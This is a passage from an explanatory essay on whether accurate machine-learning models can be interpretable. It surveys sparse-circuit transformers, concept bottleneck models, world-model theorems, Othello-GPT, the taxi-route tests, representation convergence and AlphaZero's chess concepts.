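Suppose the more accurate model has a million weights of 16 bits each, and the less accurate one is so small that we can ignore its size. The more accurate model takes up 16 million bits and saves 2 bits a word, so the total length of model and encoded text is shorter with it only if the text is longer than 8 million words. More data justifies a larger model, so a system can compress a huge body of data very well and still be far too long for anyone to read.

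Even a short program may be impossible to follow. Newton's equations for three bodies that attract one another take up a few lines, but as Sarkar notes, they have no general solution, so physicists work out approximate positions numerically. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, compare a model's interpretability to its description length. But they also note that physicists know the laws behind a detailed simulation of the universe that runs on Newtonian gravity, and often still find it hard to explain why a galaxy in it has a particular shape.

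Two examples count against Rao's view that a function's Kolmogorov complexity equals the least mental effort needed to understand it, one in each direction. A program that plays perfect chess has low Kolmogorov complexity because it would fit on a page. It would try every legal continuation to the end of the game, then choose the move whose worst result is best. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, and this program would not finish before the sun burned out. Anyone can understand its method, but nobody can use it to predict the program's next move. A telephone directory has high Kolmogorov complexity because its numbers follow almost no pattern that could shorten it, yet anyone who knows the alphabet can use it.

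### Networks trained with few connections

The theory doesn't determine how much accuracy is lost, so researchers have to measure it. One way is to train a neural network to be readable and compare its accuracy with that of an ordinary one. A network is made of connected units called neurons, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one neuron affects another. In an ordinary, or dense, network, each neuron connects to thousands of others, and most neurons respond to many unrelated things.

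In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models.

To measure interpretability, the team wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, the model has to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit (a set of neurons and other internal parts, with the connections between them) that could still do the task after they froze every other part at its average value. They counted a model as more interpretable if its circuits had fewer connections.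 A sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code about equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another responds in opposite ways to single and double ones. A later part of the network finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. When Gao and colleagues deleted only the circuits, performance on the tasks collapsed, which is good evidence that the explanations are faithful.

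The team also tested its explanation of another circuit by using it to predict mistakes. This circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. The team found that the circuit estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. A very long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model write one closing bracket when two are needed. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. An explanation that predicts failures on unusual inputs makes the model simulatable beyond ordinary cases.

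How much accuracy the team gave up for readability depended on the size of the model. At a fixed size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller and the predictions worse, as the trade-off argument would suggest. But wider models consistently had smaller circuits for the same quality of prediction. When the team made a model larger and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, both prediction and readability improved. Training on more data also improved prediction, but it generally made the circuits larger.

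Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. They also found it hard to keep sparse models interpretable with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Gao and colleagues' successes were on easy tasks. They chose three circuits that looked simple and studied them by hand, spending about a day of a researcher's time on each. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain unexplained and that the method may not extend to more capable systems. Gao and colleagues also raise the possibility that such systems do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case more computing power would not help.

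Later work supports the basic finding. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. They trained 35 small models on children's stories and fitted a formula for the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

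loss ≈ 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

M is the width of the layers that contain the neurons, and K is how many neurons in each of those layers can be active at once. According to this formula, cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers about 2.3 times as wide cancels the increase.

To score readability, Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe what each of 100 neurons responds to, then use only that description to guess which new pieces of text would activate the neuron. Random guessing would score 0.5. Neurons in their main sparse model scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 in a dense model with the same loss. The sparse model needed layers eight times as wide to reach that loss. These are five-layer models trained on very simple stories, so the extra width needed could be quite different for a large system.

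Deleting connections from a finished network doesn't seem to make its circuits simpler. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% of the weights from an image classifier, then retrained it until its accuracy was within a few points of the original's. Zhang looked for the circuit behind each of 100 kinds of object and compared circuits that had the same fidelity, measured by Cohen's kappa. The pruned network's circuits had slightly more parts than the original's, which averaged about 11,000. Gao and colleagues imposed sparsity during training, which may be why their circuits were simpler. But they also used code and far easier tasks, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the cause.

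### Networks that must use named concepts

Even in a sparse network, someone has to work out what each neuron responds to. In a concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, people choose the concepts in advance. One part of the network turns the input into values for a list of named concepts, and another part predicts the answer from those values alone. To grade the damage in a knee X-ray, for example, the concepts might include the space in the joint and the presence of bone spurs. During training, the model minimises

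error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. A doctor who sees that the model has missed a bone spur can correct that value and get a new grade.

Koh and colleagues reported accuracy competitive with that of ordinary networks in grading X-rays and identifying birds. Experts in both fields already had good lists of concepts. Where the list is incomplete, the model has to lose some accuracy, because it must give the same answer to any two inputs with the same concept values. A model that had to predict the office lock from the single concept "valid badge" could be right on at most seven of the eight inputs. Adding the guard and the alarm as concepts would fix this, but only if someone knew that they mattered. People also have to label every concept in the training data, which is expensive.

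Even with an incomplete list, a model can learn to encode the missing information in the values of the listed items. Suppose the lock model records "valid badge" as a number between 0 and 1. It could learn to give most valid badges 0.9, but give them 0.7 when the alarm is on and there is no guard. The second part of the model could then learn to open the door only above 0.8, which would make the model right on all eight inputs. Both numbers seem to mean that the badge is valid, but they also carry information about the guard and the alarm. If the door stayed shut at 0.7, an explanation that cited only the badge would be unfaithful.

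Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, call this concept leakage and consider it the most fundamental drawback of models trained on labelled concepts. Some researchers have tried to prevent it by adding unnamed concepts that the model defines itself, or a side channel that carries information from the image directly to the answer. Either change makes leakage through the named concepts less likely, but part of the decision then depends on unnamed concepts or a side channel that people can't read. Sinha and Zhang compared ten designs on six properties, including resistance to leakage, and none had all six.

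The concept names can also mislead people about what the model has seen. Sinha and Zhang describe an experiment in which researchers covered the part of an image that contained a concept, and the models still gave values for it. The models may have inferred it from the rest of the image, and such inferences may often be correct. But a doctor who reads "bone spurs: yes" can't assume that the network detected the spurs themselves in the X-ray.

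## Whether accurate prediction requires a world model

The hopeful argument assumes that a system needs a world model to predict accurately in new situations. People still cite Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", for the claim in its title, but its proof shows much less. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that, under the theorem, a controller that takes the same action in every situation can count as a model. They also cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't need internal models because the world is its own best model.

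### Agents that cope with change

More recent theorems use a stricter definition of a model. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider a system that makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis, in an environment whose parts affect one another. They ask what the system must have learned if it still decides well after someone changes those parts.

Their proof looks for the point at which the best decision flips. In an invented example, a café's software decides each night whether to order an extra batch of bread. The batch gains £8 if the morning is busy and loses £2 if it is quiet, so ordering it pays off when the chance of a busy morning is above 20%. An observer tells the software that the train station next door will be open on a fraction q of days, and that on all other days the police will seal off the street, so nobody will come. If p is the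 chance of a busy morning when the station is open, the overall chance is q × p. Suppose the software starts ordering the extra batch when q passes 0.5. Then

0.5 × p = 20%, so p = 40%

The observer repeats the test with the station closed, and the software now starts ordering when q passes 0.8, which gives p = 25%. The observer has learned from the software's decisions alone that opening the station raises the chance of a busy morning from 25% to 40%. The software must have encoded both numbers in some form to switch at the right points.

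Richens and Everitt show that this method recovers the causal structure (which variables affect which, and how strongly) of almost any such environment. If the decisions are only nearly optimal, the recovered model is approximate and may leave out weak causes.

The assumptions are strong. The system must make good decisions after any change to any relevant variable, without retraining, though it is told what has changed. Richens and Everitt also assume that the system's decision doesn't affect the environment, which they think is mainly a simplifying assumption. The pneumonia models would not have met the main condition. To stay accurate after hospitals stopped sending patients with asthma to intensive care, a model would have had to represent what intensive care does.

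The 2025 theorem covers agents that act step by step in an environment with a finite number of states and fixed rules. The agent can see its current state and can get from any state to any other. The agent's goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, and for every such goal, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. A world model here is a table P of the probabilities that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, much like LeCun's "state, action, next state".

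Suppose a robot pushes a stiff door that opens 70% of the time. An observer lets it choose between two goals for its next ten pushes, either that the door opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times. The robot has to begin with a different move for each goal, so the observer can see which it has chosen. When r is 6, the door has a 65% chance of opening more than six times, so a good robot chooses that goal. When r is 7, the door has a 62% chance of opening at most seven times, so the robot switches to the other goal. The observer can work out from this switch that the door opens between about 65% and 74% of the time. With a hundred pushes, that range is only about one percentage point wide.

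Richens and colleagues turn this into a limit on the error in each recovered probability P̂:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a probability of 70%, an optimal agent for 101-step goals must encode the probability to within 6.5 percentage points. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as an optimal one must be just as precise if it maintains that rate on 1,001-step goals. Long tasks therefore require a good model even from agents that usually fail at them.

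The error limit can be too loose to ensure that a model includes rare events such as accidents, which are often what people most want explained. If an event happens 1% of the time, the limit for the perfect agent with 101 steps is 1.4 percentage points, so the model could still give the event a probability of zero.

The theorem also fails for agents that only have to reach their goal in the next step. Such an agent only has to identify which action is most likely to work, not how likely that action is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover useful information about the probabilities from the agent's choices.

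They tested a version of the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The recovered models still had a low average error, and it fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

### What it means to contain a model

Richens and colleagues use "contain" in a weaker sense than usual. They prove that someone who questions the agent enough can work out the environment's probabilities from its choices, but they state that they don't prove the agent uses a model to plan. Their proof applies however the agent is built, so it also covers a lookup table that lists the right action for every goal and situation. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg object to calling a lookup table a model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that on some uses of the term,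 any policy for choosing actions can be seen as implicitly containing a world model.

Richens and colleagues hope that extracting world models from agents will make the agents easier to interpret. Someone who had the extracted model and knew the goal could often predict what a near-optimal agent would do, which would make the agent more simulatable. But the model describes the agent's environment, such as how often a door opens, and a robot might make the same choices without calculating that frequency.

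The theorem doesn't apply directly to language models, which learn to predict text and observe only part of the world that the text describes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend it to agents that observe only part of their environment. To find out whether a network trained only to predict has a world model, researchers have mostly examined the network's internals.

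### Othello-GPT

The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained it to continue these lists without giving it the rules or telling it that there was a board. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and every move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show who holds which square.

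After Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorizing games can't explain this result. Researchers trained a new network after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and it still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on the full range of games.

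The team then trained probes to classify each square of the board as black, white or empty from the network's internal activity. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of the squares, not much better than probes of an untrained network. A slightly more complex probe misclassified only 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% in an untrained network. A sufficiently powerful probe could compute the board from any record of the moves, but this one couldn't do so from an untrained network, so training must have given the network most of what the probe was reading.

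*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later showed that linear probes do work if they classify each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. The network hadn't changed, so a failed probe may mean only that researchers looked for the information in the wrong form.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. The triage assistant's network might encode each patient's age clearly enough for a probe to read, even if age had no effect on the ranking. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change the encoded information and see whether the output changes to match.

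Li and colleagues adjusted Othello-GPT's internal activity until the probe reported a different colour for one disc, and left the list of moves unchanged. If the network used the internal board to predict moves, its predictions should then be legal on the edited board. The team compared its top predictions with the legal moves on that board and counted both wrong and missing moves. Over 1,000 edits, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if the predictions had stayed the same. Another 1,000 edits produced boards that no legal game could reach, so the network could not have learned the right moves for them by seeing them in training. The average for those boards was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 if the predictions had stayed the same.

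Richens and colleagues warn that evidence from interventions can be circular. Researchers who assume that an agent will respond sensibly when they edit its model have already assumed much of what they want to prove. This warning applies less to Othello-GPT, because the team measured how well the network responded. But the edits show only that the network has a model of the current board. *MetaOthello* (2026) distinguishes this from a model that predicts change, which is the kind the 2025 theorem is about.

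### Taxi routes with detours

Predicting legal next steps can be a very weak test of whether a network has recovered the rules. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. Any column is a legal move until it is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has recovered the rules if it is right about every possible next step after every possible sequence, but the random program shows that being right almost all the time is not enough to establish this.

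The main experiment used taxi trips in Manhattan, which was represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". One network learned from shortest routes and another from routes that wandered at random. The shortest-route network met the usual standards for having learned the map. On new trips, it produced a valid route 99% of the time, and 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. A probe could identify the taxi's current intersection from the network's internal activity 91% of the time.

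Two taxis that reach the same corner by different streets and have the same destination have the same valid routes ahead of them, so a network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations for both. The shortest-route network did so for only 10% of the positions tested, and the random-route network for 50%. Vafa and colleagues used a probability threshold of 1% for counting a turn as allowed. Lowering it to one in a million raised the shortest-route network's score to 70%, but the network still did badly at telling different positions apart.

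The team also drew the map that best fitted the random-route network's directions, adding false streets only when no real street would work. The map had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. To check whether occasional random errors could have caused this, the team added errors to correct routes at the same rate and drew a second map from them, which looked much more like Manhattan.

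Finally, they introduced detours. At each turn, with some fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with another valid turn and let it continue from there. The map stayed the same, although Quanta Magazine described the test as blocking 1% of the streets. They ran the same tests on two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on random games and the other on championship games.

| Network and training data | Valid, no detours | Valid, 1% detours | Valid, 10% detours | Same continuations from the same position |
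|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 10% |
| Taxi, random routes | 99% | 99% | 100% | 50% |
| Othello, championship games | 100% | 66% | 5% | 0% |
| Othello, random games | 100% | 99% | 97% | 98% |

Without detours, the four networks perform almost identically. With detours, the two trained on random play or random routes do far better. Those two also had much more data, but variety seems to matter more than quantity. Vafa and colleagues trained another taxi network on about ten times as many near-shortest routes as the shortest-route network had seen, and it handled detours even less well. Variety may matter because, as the theorems suggest, only a network that has to handle many situations needs a model that covers them.

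The random-route network also shows that handling one kind of change doesn't require a fully coherent world model. It handled detours almost perfectly but treated half of the matching positions inconsistently.

General-purpose language models had a similar weakness. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people in three seats when the clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two sets of clues allowed exactly the same arrangements, it accepted the same further statements for both only 21% of the time. Newer models may do better.

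Later researchers have questioned parts of the taxi result and reused the test. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) points out that a network with a sound map may still fail because it can't plan a long route, and uses test trips that don't require longer planning than the training trips did. It also reports that networks with more layers performed substantially better, but depth can't be the whole explanation, since the 2024 network trained on near-shortest routes already had 48 layers. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) uses the taxi test because it exposes impossible routes that are hard to detect one step at a time. The paper tries to fix this problem by training networks to predict several steps ahead.

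### Orbits without gravity

A network that predicts routes needs a map to recover from detours, but one that predicts planets' orbits might do very well without anything like Newton's laws. Kepler predicted orbits almost perfectly by describing them as ellipses with the sun at one focus. He couldn't explain why planets moved that way, and his ellipses didn't help with other problems. Newton's law of gravitation explains the ellipses and much else.

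In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested which kind of knowledge a network acquires. They simulated planets orbiting suns under Newton's laws and trained a network to predict the planets' positions. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples that gave the true force on a planet at each point. A network that had already learned Newtonian mechanics should have learned to predict these forces easily.

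The network's force predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues repeated the exercise across many solar systems and searched for the formula that best described the predicted forces. The formulas they found looked nothing like Newton's law of gravitation and changed with the sample of solar systems. They conclude that the network had learned separate rules of thumb for different cases.

Their more general test measures inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some patterns over others when the data fit several. In Othello, for example, they give every board a random label, 0 or 1, and train the network on a few lists of moves, each paired with the label of the resulting board. If the network relies on the board, it should give the same label to two lists that lead to the same board. The networks they tested tended instead to group boards by their legal next moves. This is compatible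 with the results of editing Othello-GPT, because a network may represent the whole board and use it to choose moves, yet rely on something narrower when it learns a new task.

The orbit experiment shows that the network didn't readily reuse a model of its solar systems to calculate forces. It doesn't prove that the network had no such model. Little in its training required it to learn about forces, because the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another and ellipses were enough to predict each orbit. More data of this kind might not help. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that gravitational forces failed to appear even after training on 20 billion tokens (small units of data). It calls the reason unclear and investigates how a network's inductive biases affect which model it learns.

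### When the right model gives the wrong explanation

The first premise is therefore true only of some kinds of accuracy. High accuracy on familiar cases is weak evidence of a world model, because local patterns can produce it. Accuracy after a change is better evidence, but mainly for the parts of the model needed to handle that change. Detours, for example, test whether a network represents which streets connect, but not whether it represents their lengths. The theorems guarantee a full model only for agents that perform well across a very wide range of changes or long goals, and no one has shown that a current language model does.

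This can mislead anyone who explains an accurate system. Suppose a taxi dispatcher asks why the shortest-route network sent a car east, and a colleague looks at a street map and answers that the street ahead is one-way. Both the street and the network's avoidance of it are as the colleague describes, but the colleague is assuming that the network has a map. Someone who believed the explanation would expect the network to find another way after a wrong turn, yet with detours at 10% of turns, it fails on 92% of trips.

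A physicist could make the same mistake by saying that the orbit network predicts a curved path because the sun pulls on the planet. The sun's pull does curve the planet's path, but as far as the experiments show, the network's prediction doesn't depend on any such force, so the explanation is unfaithful to the network.

An accurate system gives the outputs that the true model would give, so an explanation based on the true model matches its outputs whether or not the system uses that model. Checking the explanation against ordinary cases therefore wouldn't reveal that the system doesn't use the true model. As the system becomes more accurate, the cases that could show the explanation to be false become rarer, and people have more reason to believe it.

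## Whether people can read a system's world model

A system can have an accurate world model that nobody can read. For example, the world model in Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero's proof blends position with colour. The second premise of the hopeful argument is that accurate systems will use concepts that people share, so someone who looks inside a system will recognise them.

### Olah's conjecture

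In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (2019) reports that Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI, expected models to become harder to interpret at first as they get stronger, then easier, then harder again.

The simplest models, such as linear regression, are easy to read. Somewhat stronger models are messier. Olah's explanation is that they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need, so they rely on confused ones that only roughly fit. A small image classifier might use one neuron for both wheels and clock faces, while a larger one has room to separate them, which makes its concepts crisper. Olah found InceptionV1, a classifier from 2014, easier to interpret than AlexNet, a less accurate one from 2012. He guessed that models would keep getting easier to interpret until they performed about as well as people. After that, he expected their concepts to stay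 crisp but become "quite alien".

Discussing mechanistic interpretability, Olah imagined translating a network into code that people could understand, though it might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. A reader could check any part of the code without being able to predict what the whole program would do.

Hubinger warns that the account is his own interpretation of Olah's views. He also suspects that the final fall depends on people reading the model unaided, and that with AI assistance they might still understand stronger models. The post names only one pair of classifiers as evidence for the rise in the middle.

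### Why different learners might share concepts

That rise depends on strong models learning concepts that people already have. John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, offers a general reason to expect this, which he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. Most details of a thing don't noticeably affect things far away from it, so a summary is enough to predict its effects there. For example, a cook can judge whether soup will burn someone's mouth from its temperature, without knowing the path of every molecule. Wentworth proposes that people's everyday concepts are such summaries, and that very different learners will find the same ones because the world determines which details have effects elsewhere.

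Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have proved a precise version. Suppose a cinema is showing one of several films, and the audience leaves by two doors. Let X₁ be what a listener hears at the north door and X₂ what a listener hears at the south door. Either is enough to work out the film, R. Now take any model of the evening with a hidden variable M that accounts for all the similarity between the two conversations, so that X₁ and X₂ are independent once M is known. Then M must determine R. The proof is short:

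R = f(X₁) = g(X₂)

Given M, f(X₁) and g(X₂) are independent. But they are the same quantity, R, and a quantity that is independent of itself can't vary. So once M is known, R is fixed. Any learner that fully accounts for the match between the two doors must therefore have the information about which film was on, whatever its architecture.

The theorem covers concepts that can be inferred from each of several separate parts of the world. "Which film" is one, but "whether the film was any good" may not be. The theorem also doesn't establish how M stores the film's identity, which could be scrambled across a thousand numbers. In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed Wentworth's work and argued that his theorems did not yet support the broad hypothesis, which also had little experimental evidence.

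Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a similar claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* and offer experiments to support it. They argue that networks trained on different kinds of data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the networks are recovering the world that casts them.

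Huh and colleagues give three reasons why different networks may come to represent the world in similar ways. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to be able to represent the best solution. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the options further.

They also prove convergence in an idealised world where images and text both record every event without losing anything. A network f learns to distinguish observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. In the best such network, the similarity of two observations a and b is

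f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b)) ] + constant

If snow and skis occur together eight times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is log 8 plus the constant. This is true whether the network learned from photographs or from captions, because both record the same events.

But even perfect convergence of this kind would not make a network readable, because a rotation can scramble the coordinates of its representations without changing how similar they are to one another. Two networks' representations could also match each other but not people's. Convergence would still help researchers who had interpreted one network, because they could apply their findings to the next.

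### How much the models agree

Huh and colleagues measured agreement between two models by comparing each item's nearest neighbours in both, using pictures with captions. Suppose a vision model places a photograph of a poodle closest to photographs of a sheep and a wolf, while a language model places the poodle's caption closest to the captions for the wolf and a kennel. The models share one neighbour out of two, so the poodle scores 0.5. The final score is the average over all items.

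Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks agreed more with one another. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with vision models. But the highest score between language and vision was only 0.16, meaning that the two models shared an average of 1.6 out of ten nearest neighbours in a set of 1,024 picture–caption pairs. Chance would give a score of about 0.01, so the models clearly have something in common. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

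Later researchers have disputed what the scores show. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues found in 2025 that agreement depends on how much information the two kinds of data share. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two ways larger models can score higher without being more alike. On measures that compare all the similarities at once, networks with wide layers score above zero even when they are unrelated. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

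Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions among the pictures many times, recalculating the best match each time, and counting only agreement that exceeded nearly all the shuffled scores. With agreement measured by centred kernel alignment (CKA), one global measure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. With agreement measured by nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which things are close to each other, but not on how far apart things are.

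*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that even the shared neighbourhoods are coarse. In a set of 1,024 pictures, two models may pick the same neighbour only because the set contains nothing closer. If the set contained more cars, a vision model might match a car to one in the same pose, while a language model might match its caption to one about the same make. Enlarging the set to 15 million reduced agreement between vision and language models on the ten nearest neighbours from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on enlarged sets.

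Agreement was stable when Koepke and colleagues defined the neighbourhood as the nearest 1% of items, so that it grew with the set. Vision and language models therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the items within each category differently. More detailed captions improved agreement only up to a length of 100 to 250 words. Among recent language models, those with better scores on reasoning tests no longer agreed more closely with vision models.

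The dispute isn't settled. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that looking for ten neighbours among millions is a finer test than looking among a thousand, which explains at least part of the fall. They also show that correcting the best match across layers can remove a trend seen at fixed layers. For one family of language models, the correction turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85. They consider global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates agreement about relations from agreement about distances, and according to Shi and colleagues it reports shared relations on a global scale too. Its evidence is a network that joins all the items using links with the shortest total length. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links two models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour.

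If the agreement is mostly coarse, its usefulness depends on the decision the reader has to make. For example, two models might both group elderly patients with breathing trouble together, but ranking those patients for triage depends on the differences between them.

Models that represent inputs similarly may also diverge before they work out their answers. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 reasoning problems to 16 language models. Similarity between the models' internal representations, measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA), was 0.875 in the earlier layers and 0.274 in the later ones, where a probe could begin to predict whether the model would answer correctly. Except in mathematics, models were also more alike on problems that most of them failed than on those that most solved, which is the opposite of what a shared model of reality should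 produce.

Untrained models scored 0.864 with one another, almost as high as the 0.875, and Usama and Chang conclude that much of the agreement comes from architecture rather than learning. They also tested whether the models used some of the information they shared. A probe trained on one model could predict another model's correct answers slightly better than a constant guess (66% of the time against 62.9%), but deleting the information it relied on changed at most 5.5% of answers. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that researchers also need to study how a system uses its representations, because similarity alone may be partly spurious.

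Two networks can behave identically yet differ greatly in readability. In 2025 Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One had evolved on a website where visitors chose the images they liked, and the other was trained in the ordinary way to copy the finished picture. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the mouth or close an eye, while changing one in the trained network tended to distort the whole picture. These networks are tiny, but they show that correct output doesn't guarantee an orderly internal model.

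### Image classifiers and human vision

Image classifiers allow a more direct comparison with people, who can recognise the same objects. In 2022 Thomas Fel and colleagues compared 84 classifiers with records of which parts of a picture people rely on. They found that as classifiers became more accurate, the parts they relied on differed more from those people used. A classifier might, for instance, recognise a fish partly by the hands of the angler holding it. But when the team added the human records to the training, classifiers became more accurate and relied on parts closer to those people used.

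In 2023 Drew Linsley and colleagues reported a similar reversal in comparisons with the brain. As early networks became more accurate, they got better at predicting the activity of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, an area that helps primates recognise objects. The newer, more accurate networks predicted it worse. This bears only indirectly on explanation, since a network could match neurons closely and still be hard for a person to read.

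Roland Zimmermann and colleagues tested readability directly that year. They showed people pictures that strongly activated one unit of a network and pictures that barely activated it. The participants then saw two new pictures and had to say which would activate the unit more. Across more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine models, no model proved easier to read than GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, the classifier that Olah had found much clearer than its predecessor. The latest models seemed harder to read, so whatever improvement Olah saw had not continued.

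Newer studies support the earlier findings about single units but report better results on similarity to the brain. In 2024 Zimmermann's team automated its test, applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 models, and found that more accurate models tended to have less readable units. In 2025 Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf published a comparison of over 600 vision models trained under controlled conditions. As the models grew, their behaviour became more like that of primates, while their match to neurons levelled off instead of falling. Joséphine Raugel and colleagues reported the same year that larger size, longer training and more human-centred images each made one family of vision models more similar to human brain activity. So the decline that Linsley found doesn't hold for all vision models.

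Single units may also be the wrong thing to read, because a network can represent more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many of them. The weight-sparse transformers described earlier reduce this mixing during training, but researchers can also try to undo it afterwards. In 2024 Olah, by then at Anthropic, and his colleagues trained a second network to separate the internal activity of Claude 3 Sonnet, a large language model, into as many as 34 million "features". Many were readable, including one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. This supports the rising part of Olah's curve better than the classifier results do, but the set of features was incomplete. The model could name every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them.

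### Chess concepts inside AlphaZero

Chess is a test of the last part of the curve, where a system is much better than any person. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, so any human concepts inside it can't have come from human data.

Even a perfectly readable model of what follows from each action isn't enough to explain a system's choice. AlphaZero's programmers, for example, supplied the rules, so it doesn't have to learn how the pieces move. A search explores sequences of moves, and a neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. People can read the rules and could print out every sequence that the search explored, but they still wouldn't know why AlphaZero rates the position at the end of one sequence above the position at the end of another, because those ratings come from the network.

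McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched the network for human concepts. They took many of these from Stockfish, a chess program whose developers had written formulas for scoring such things as material, mobility, king safety and threats. They added 116 of their own, including forks and pins. For each concept c, they trained a linear probe to predict its value in a position x from the network's internal activity z(x):

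c(x) ≈ w · z(x) + b

The team also trained probes on the board itself and on random values, to check that the network's processing contributed to the results. Many concepts were easier to predict from the network's activity than from the board. Early in training, material was the main predictor of AlphaZero's judgement of a position, and king safety and mobility became important only later. Concepts developed very similarly in a second training run.

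This is good evidence that a superhuman system can have recognisably human concepts without learning from people. However, the probes usually reconstructed the concepts incompletely. They also show only correlation, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. Editing Othello-GPT's internal board representation showed that the network used it, but a probe for king safety can't show that AlphaZero chose a move to protect its king. Probes also can't find concepts that nobody thought to look for.

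Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, went looking for those. When AlphaZero prefers one line of play to another, they reasoned, some concept may account for the difference. They searched for a direction v in the network's activity, using as few components as possible, that scored the preferred line at least as high as the rejected one at every step t:

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)

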